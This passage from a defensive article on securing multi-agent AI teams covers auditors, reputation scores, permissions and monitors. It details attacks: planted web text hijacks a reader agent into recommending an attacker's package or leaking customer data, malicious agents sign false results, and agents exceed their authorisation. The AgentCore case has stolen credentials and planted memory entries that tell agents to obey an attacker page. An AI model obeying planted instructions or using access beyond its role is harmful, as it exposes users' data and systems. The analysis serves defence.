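They suggest that reputation could reveal over time which member of such a pair is malicious. If a malicious agent causes 12 disputes, four with each of three neighbours, it collects 12 marks and each neighbour only four. They did not test this, and an attacker could defeat it by always causing disputes with the same neighbour, because both would then collect 12.

### How the auditor reached 98%

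Most of the attacks break no rule of the protocol, since an agent can properly sign a false result. For these cases, a language model reads a summary of each step (what the agent received, did, produced and passed on) and names the malicious agent. Laws and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol for this.

Averaged over the 13 attacks, the agents the auditor blamed included the malicious one 98% of the time. In four of the attacks, the violation implicated two agents, so half of the blame fell on an honest one, which lowers the average precision to 83%. The auditor did worst on the attack most like the reader's, in which the malicious agent passes on a false intermediate result. There, its blame included the malicious agent 83% of the time.

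The auditor's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. Laws and colleagues compared three versions on seven of the attacks. With one, adapted from research on ordinary failures, the auditor had to identify the agent whose mistake led to the wrong solution, and it found the attacker 64% of the time. With their own version, which described an attacker's three possible goals: wrong answers, higher costs and stolen information, it found the attacker 96% of the time. The difference was largest when an agent asked another for its stored tasks, where the rate rose from 14% to 100%. That is understandable, since stealing data need not cause a wrong solution. Adding a list of the specific attacks raised the average only to 97%.

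The auditor also had an easier task than an auditor in a real team would. According to the printed instructions, "exactly one agent" is an adversary, and the model should choose one even if none is obviously malicious. A random guess among four agents would be right 25% of the time. The experiments excluded collusion, so they do not show what happens when two members are hijacked. An auditor that must name one agent could catch at most one of them and would implicitly clear the other.

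### When nobody attacked

Laws and colleagues report no results on clean runs. The results would be poor under the printed instructions, because the model has to accuse someone every time. They intend users to call the auditor only when something looks wrong, such as an incorrect answer or a large bill. But even with no malicious agent, the GPT-6.1 Sol teams got 9% of the tasks wrong and the Qwen teams 62%.

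A better auditor could answer "nobody", but as with DynaTrust's alarms, most of its accusations would be false if attacks were rare. The figures in this example are assumed, apart from the 98%. Suppose outsiders attack 1% of tasks, the auditor names the right member in 98% of attacks, and it falsely accuses someone in 5% of clean tasks. Out of 10,000 tasks:

| | Tasks | Accusations |
|---|---|---|
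| Attacked | 100 | 98 correct |
| Clean | 9,900 | 495 false |

Only 98 of the 593 accusations are correct, or about one in six. Auditing only suspicious tasks raises that share to 83% if one in five of those tasks is really an attack. But the outsider's package leaves the invoices correct, so nobody would have a reason to call the auditor.

The assumed rates are not unusually pessimistic. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on 558 attacks and 169 harmless scenarios. The monitor estimates how strongly each agent's activity predicts what the others do next, and raises an alarm when influence starts to spread and reinforce itself. With false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, it detected 87% of attacks in one type of team and 84% in another. It correctly identified the agent where the attack began in 73 to 86% of successful attacks. If 1% of runs were attacks, about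 15% of alarms would be real at the 87% detection rate, and at most about 13% would also identify the right agent.

Benchmarks made only of failed runs cannot show how often an auditor accuses an innocent party when nothing has gone wrong. For example, all 12,326 runs in *Who&When Pro* failed. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested clean runs in a simulated supply chain, where six agents each handled one stage and filed a report for an auditor to read. In 7,996 clean runs where no agent reported a problem, the auditor accused nobody. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34% of runs with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 63% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

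In an earlier version of the instructions, Arslan told the auditor that a defect existed, much as Laws and colleagues state in theirs that there is an adversary. In clean runs where every agent had stayed silent, the auditor then agreed there was a defect 62% of the time with one set of agents and 83% with the other. Arslan thinks the auditor was obeying the prompt, but the result is still a reason not to tell an auditor what it is supposed to find out.

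### Members that point at each other

Arslan's reports included a line in which each agent could name the stage it suspected, and the auditor relied heavily on that line. With GPT-4.1 Mini agents, when none of them had named the true origin of a defect, the auditor found the origin 4% of the time from the reports and 60% of the time from the original documents. Deleting only that line from the reports raised the 4% to 45%.

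When an agent had named the right stage, however, deleting its accusation lowered accuracy from 71% to 56%. On these figures, removing members' accusations improves overall accuracy if more than about a quarter of them are wrong. In a second simulation, based on a software delivery chain, deleting the accusations helped even more when the agents were wrong and did no clear harm when they were right.

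Wrong suggestions from the agents also misled stronger auditors. In those cases, GPT-5 found the true origin 5% of the time with one set of agents and 16% with the other, and Claude Sonnet 5 found it 14% and 46% of the time. Both models did better with both sets of agents without the suggestions.

None of Arslan's agents was trying to mislead the auditor, but a hijacked member could. For example, a hijacked reader could add to its report that the coder seems to have misused the package. If the auditor repeats this, the coder loses reputation for a failure the reader caused. This would be harder to do if the auditor saw members' observations but not their accusations.

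Honest members' accusations can also be biased. When a required record was missing, the GPT-4.1 Mini agents blamed the first stage 95% of the time, regardless of where the gap arose. A reputation system that counted those accusations would mostly reflect which agent came first in the chain.

### Whose instructions the sender was following

A signature shows which agent sent a message, but not whose instructions that agent was following. A hijacked reader still has its own key, so its false summary carries a valid signature. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes signed outputs as evidence of what an agent emitted and how the task reached it, not as claims about its behaviour. In that design, the software around the agent signs the outputs, so the language model never handles the key. This protects the key but doesn't protect the model from malicious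 instructions in the text it reads.

Signing the user's permission helps in some cases. *HDP* (2026) gives agents signed tokens that record what a person delegated to them, so that a later audit can spot an injected action without a valid token. The audit would show that the hijacked reader lacked permission if it sent out the customer list, but not if it recommended the outsider's package, because the planner had asked it for a recommendation. Signing of any kind is also rare. *HDP* cites a 2025 survey in which only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests.

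The record that Laws and colleagues designed can sometimes reveal whose instructions an agent followed. When the malicious agent told another to give a wrong answer, the obedient agent signed the answer, yet the auditor named the malicious one 99% of the time because the instruction was also a signed message in the record. The record holds what each agent did and passed on, but not everything it read, so the forum page is missing from it. The auditor can therefore trace the page's instructions only as far as the agent that read them, and can't tell whether that agent was hijacked or malicious.

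Finding the page requires a log of the agent's steps. *AgentTracer* (2026) traces a harmful action back to the point where the injected text came in. It works best when agents record their reasoning before each tool call, and less well when it has only tool records. It can also follow injected text through memory. In an exploratory test on 45 attacks that began in one session and took effect in another, it found the entry point more than 85% of the time.

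*AGATE* (2026) makes a related check before an action takes place, covering who authorised the action and where its material came from. This could stop an agent from using a valid permission to carry out a stranger's request. The paper's analysis of failures identifies legitimate reuse of content as a difficulty, which the software team would face immediately. The planner asked the reader to find a package on the web, so an honest recommendation and the outsider's would both have the planner's authorisation and contain a name copied from an outside page.

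## What to do with a suspected member

When a member's score drops, the planner has to respond before anyone knows whether that member is weak, misled, hijacked or malicious. The score may have dropped because of another member's mistake. The right response depends on how much harm the member could do next and how much the team would lose if the suspicion were wrong.

### Five responses

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves in place | Cost if the member is innocent |
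|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight | Its answers deciding a vote | Its tools and its access to data | Small, if others can do the same job |
| No further selection | New work going to it | Its credentials and everything it wrote earlier | The team loses a worker, which can't earn its score back |
| Fewer permissions | Actions that need the lost permissions | Bad work within the remaining ones | Some jobs need another member or a person's approval |
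| Quarantine | Its messages, tool calls and notes | Text it has already passed on | Its work stops during the investigation |
| Reset | Planted text in its own context | Planted text in shared notes, and a malicious member's goal | It loses unfinished work |

Giving a suspected member's answers less weight helps only when several members answer the same question. The software team has only one reader, so its summary reaches the coder whatever weight the reader has. Lowering a tester's weight also doesn't stop it from leaking data, which requires restricting its permissions or quarantining it.

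The owner should quarantine a suspected member before resetting it, because its context may contain the planted text. The owner could use that text to identify which page to block and which notes to clean. A reset deletes this evidence unless someone saves a copy first.

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, so the first response should be cheap to reverse. Suppose one alarm in six is correct and a hijacked reader would do another $600 of damage if the team did nothing. Acting on an alarm prevents $100 of damage on average. Taking away the reader's access to customer data for a day is worth it if the delay costs $10, but replacing the reader for $250 is not. If three alarms in four were correct, acting would prevent $450 of damage on average, and either response would be worth it.

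The owner can use all five responses because the whole team is theirs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that organisations lose this control when their agents work with other organisations' agents. If another company ran the reader, the shop could stop using it or block its access to the shop's systems, but could not reset it or inspect its context.

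### What a reputation belongs to

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus two layers of software. The harness runs the agent's loop and turns the model's output into actions, and the scaffold adds tools, memory and other services. A reputation score could belong to the model, to one running copy of the agent, to that copy's context, or to the agent's registered name.

If the forum page hijacks the reader, the fault is in that one session's context. Banning the model would discard one that works properly, and would shut down the whole team if all five members ran on it. The model's record is still useful for estimating how easily planted text takes it over. If planted text hijacked 5 of 100 sessions on one model and 1 of 100 on another, the second would probably be the better choice for the next reader, but that is no reason to distrust the first model's other 95 sessions.

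A reputation score attached to an agent's context would end with the session. That works if the fault ends then too, but not if the agent has copied planted text into shared notes, which can outlast the session.

A registered name has the opposite problem, because it can stay in use after the agent behind it has changed. If the owner moves the reader to a new model but keeps its name and its score of 0.95, the score still reflects the old model's behavior.

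A sub-agent that the planner creates for a single search has no record, so it starts at a score of 0.5 and finishes before its ratings can affect anything. Letting it inherit the planner's score would be risky, since a hijacked planner could then create any number of highly trusted helpers. A better option is to keep a score for each combination of model, instructions and tools, so that evidence accumulates over many short-lived copies. That score would estimate how well such sub-agents usually work, but not whether a particular one has just read planted text.

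Separate identities would make these records easier to keep. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) describes a service that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, previewed on 1 December 2026. The service is meant to give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. A new identity still comes without a record. KBY Technologies also says that an identity improves security only if its permissions are narrow.

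Researchers have hardly tested reputation or other defences in teams whose members change. *SoK*, the survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, examined 44 that mainly evaluate security. Teams had fixed membership in 42 of these, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents during a run.

### Harm before the score can fall

The main limit of reputation as a defence follows from how it works:

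1. A member's score falls only after someone notices bad work.
2. Until then, a hijacked member keeps the influence and permissions that its good record earned.
3. Some actions do all their harm at once, and nobody can undo them.
4. Reputation can therefore limit repeated harm, but it can't prevent a first irreversible act.

Suppose a team notices each bad act with probability d and excludes a member after noticing k of them. The member will commit k/d bad acts on average before the team excludes it. If each causes a loss of L, the expected loss is kL/d. Even if the team notices every bad act and excludes the member after the first, it still loses L.

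The table compares two attacks by a hijacked reader, using invented costs. In one, the reader wastes $50 on each of 200 jobs. In the other, it sends out the customer list once, which costs the shop $20,000.

| Rule for exclusion | Expected loss from repeated waste | Loss from one leak |
|---|---|---|
| Never exclude | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| After six noticed acts, if raters notice half | $600 | $20,000 |
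| After one noticed act, if raters notice half | $100 | $20,000 |
| After one noticed act, if raters notice all | $50 | $20,000 |

Reputation can sometimes prevent or delay serious harm. If an attacker makes small, visible mistakes first, the team may remove the member before it does anything serious. A team can also withhold sensitive permissions from newcomers until they have a record, so that a malicious member has to do useful work before it can do much damage. Neither helps when an outsider hijacks a member that already has a good record and needs it to act only once. Checking the action before it happens could prevent that harm, but doesn't require a reputation score.

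### More trust, more exposure

Granting permissions based on reputation can make a hijacking more damaging. For an agent that reads outside text, the reputation score hardly affects the chance that planted text will hijack it during its next task, but its permissions affect how much damage it could then do. Suppose the chance is 0.1%. If the hijacked agent could do $500 of damage, the expected loss is $0.50 per task. If a high score has earned it access to the customer list, and that raises the possible damage to $20,000, the expected loss is $20 per task.

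*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes a broader version of this claim. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, report that it tested several agent frameworks and found that raising trust between agents improved their results, but that the agents also revealed more than they should have and drifted beyond what they were authorised to do.

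Nipu and colleagues propose tying permissions to several trust scores, so that a member can't keep them just by being cooperative. Their system keeps five scores for each agent. These cover the reliability of its claims, its behaviour towards others, whether it keeps to its role, its accountability to other agents, and its compliance with the organisation's rules. At each step, the system does the following:

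1. It updates each score with a Beta rule that gradually forgets old results and, in the tests, counts each failure three times. An agent that passes a share ρ of its checks settles at a score of ρ / (ρ + 3(1 − ρ)). That is 0.75 for an agent that passes 90% and about 0.13 for one that passes 30%.
2. It lowers any score that depends on another low score, multiplying it by 1 − C(1 − T). Here T is the score it depends on, and C, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the dependence. If C is 0.8 and reliability has fallen to 0.13, a behaviour score of 0.82 shrinks to about 0.25.
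3. It combines the scores into Φ = (Σ αᵢTᵢᵖ)^(1/p), where αᵢ is the weight of each score and Tᵢ is its value after step 2. The weights shift towards whichever type of failure has recently done the most harm. With p = −6, the value used in the tests, low scores dominate. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 with equal weights combine to 0.34, although their ordinary average is 0.6.
4. It grants each permission only while Φ, and any individual scores that the permission requires, are above set thresholds.

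The test simulated one agent as a series of random passes and failures, without a language model. For 80 steps, the agent passed about 90% of checks of every type. It then passed only 30% of reliability checks but still passed 93% of behaviour checks. Over 400 runs, the system withdrew a high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps after the change (median 2). A system that used only behaviour checks would never have withdrawn it. When Nipu and colleagues checked their formulas, the combined score stayed within its predicted bounds in all 20,000 random cases, and the simulated scores differed from the predicted ones by 0.007 on average.

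The fast withdrawal was probably due largely to the settings. Two failed checks in a row would lower the reliability score only from 0.75 to about 0.68. If that was enough for the agent to lose its permission, its combined score must have been only slightly above the cut-off of 0.55 before the attack. An honest agent that passed 80% of its checks would settle at 0.57 on each score even before the reductions in step 2, so it would probably lose the permission too. The study does not report a rate of wrongful withdrawals.

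The system also needs a check that the compromised agent will fail. Nipu and colleagues prove that an agent with a low enough reliability score loses its high-risk permissions even if it behaves well. But a hijacked reader whose summaries stay accurate may never fail a reliability check. Even if it did, a three-step response would be too slow to stop a single leak.

### Four defences that need no record

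Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested defences that treat a trusted member and a new one alike. They used a team of six agents that analysed financial documents: an orchestrator and one agent each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 types of attack with 50 texts each, and revised texts that failed in early rounds. They ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three.

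The four defences were:

- **Signed messages.** Each message carries a signature and a record of where it came from, and agents set aside unsigned ones.
- **Sanitising.** A filter between agents checks each message's format and length and looks for instructions in what should be data.
- **Limited permissions.** Software outside the model refuses any tool call that the agent's role doesn't allow. The retrieval agent can search documents but can't run code, for example.
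- **Anomaly detection.** A separate monitor looks for unexpected recipients, unusual numbers of messages and departures from the normal order of work.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In the baseline, the agents' only defence was written instructions to refuse unauthorised requests. The last column covers attacks that disrupt how the orchestrator assigns, combines or ends work.

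| Defence | User's message | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signed messages | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Sanitising | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Limited permissions | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Averaging the table's columns, weighted by the number of attack types in each, gives the same 31.2% for the baseline but 3.2%, not 4.2%, for the combined defences. The reduction is large with either figure.

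Signing messages stopped about nine in ten attacks between agents, which is harder to explain because a hijacked agent's messages should still carry valid signatures. The researchers say that injected instructions can't forge a signature. That would explain the result if the test texts arrived as unsigned messages, but not how signing stops a hijacked reader from misleading the coder.

Sanitising stopped the most attacks through tool output, but it also flagged 2.3% of harmless text. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical job, the filter would wrongly flag at least one message in about 29% of jobs (1 − 0.977¹⁵).

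Limited permissions did little to stop agents from obeying planted text, but they blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. This blocking is the result most likely to hold for newer models, because it doesn't depend on how the model reacts. The other reductions may be smaller now, because the three models date from 2024 and current frontier models resist planted text much better. Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of texts in the final tests, and warn that attackers who adapt to the defences may do better.

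### What happens when permissions are too broad

A single agent can do a lot of damage if its permissions are too broad. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade press article, describes such a case on Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. Researchers at the security firm Zenity started by chatting with one public agent and reached every other agent in the same account and region.

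The researchers built a simple test agent, which fetched its own temporary credentials from an internal service and sent them to an outside server when asked. The credentials worked outside Amazon's platform, so the researchers could use them from their own computer. By default, the credentials covered every AgentCore agent in the region. The researchers could use them to download the agents' source code, read users' private conversations, call internal agents and collect stored keys for other services.

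They could also write to the agents' long-term memory. They planted entries telling agents to open an attacker-controlled page before every answer and follow its instructions. An attacker could leave that page harmless for weeks while the agents earned good ratings, and then change it.

Even if a reputation system had noticed the first conversation and excluded the public agent at once, the stolen credentials would have kept working until they expired, which Cornelißen says takes hours, and the planted memories would have remained after that. To stop the attack, the owner would have had to revoke the credentials and clean the memory of agents that nobody suspected.

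Zenity reported the stolen credentials to AWS in December 2025 and the broad default permissions in January 2026. AWS made stealing credentials harder in February. Sometime between late June and late September, it also narrowed the default permissions so they no longer let an agent call other agents or read private conversations. AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability and calls it "expected and documented behavior". Unit 42, the research team at security firm Palo Alto Networks, found a similar problem in AgentCore's starter toolkit. The toolkit created permissions that covered the whole account, so one agent could compromise all the others.

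### Recovery

After stopping a suspected member, the team still has to repair any damage. *SoK* distinguishes containment, which stops an attack from spreading, from recovery, which removes its effects. To recover, a team has to find everything that came from the compromised member, withdraw any authority that member passed on, repair the shared notes and files, and then check that the system is safe again.

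This work can grow quickly. If the hijacked reader saved five false notes, each of those shaped two later notes, and each of those shaped two more, the team would have 35 notes to check. Restoring Monday's backup would remove them all, but it would also delete every good note written since. The team could target its repairs better if each note listed the sources and earlier notes it drew on. Restoring a backup can't undo some kinds of harm, such as the leak of a customer list.

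*SoK* finds that researchers have evaluated recovery less directly than prevention and containment. High detection rates therefore don't show how much of the damage a team could repair, or how long the repair would take.

### What reputation adds once permissions are limited

Suppose the shop's owner lets the reader agent search the web and write summaries but gives it no access to customer data. The coder agent can install packages only from an approved list, and the owner has to approve any addition. A hijacked reader then can't leak the customer list, and it can't get the outsider's package installed unless the owner approves it. It can still write poor summaries, waste tokens and recommend bad packages that the owner might approve.

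Reputation is more useful against this remaining harm, because much of it is repeated and each instance does little damage. Scores can help the planner replace a weak reader, choose between two coders with the same permissions, or decide whose work needs a second look. They can also be used to reduce a member's permissions, but a high score should never give a member more permissions than its role needs, because that would again make the most trusted members the most valuable to hijack.

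The owner should also keep checking members with high scores. If the owner checked only members with low scores, a newly hijacked reader with a score of 0.95 could go on unchecked. If the owner instead checks one summary in five at random and can recognise a bad one, a reader that writes only bad summaries has about an 11% chance of writing ten without being caught (0.8¹⁰).
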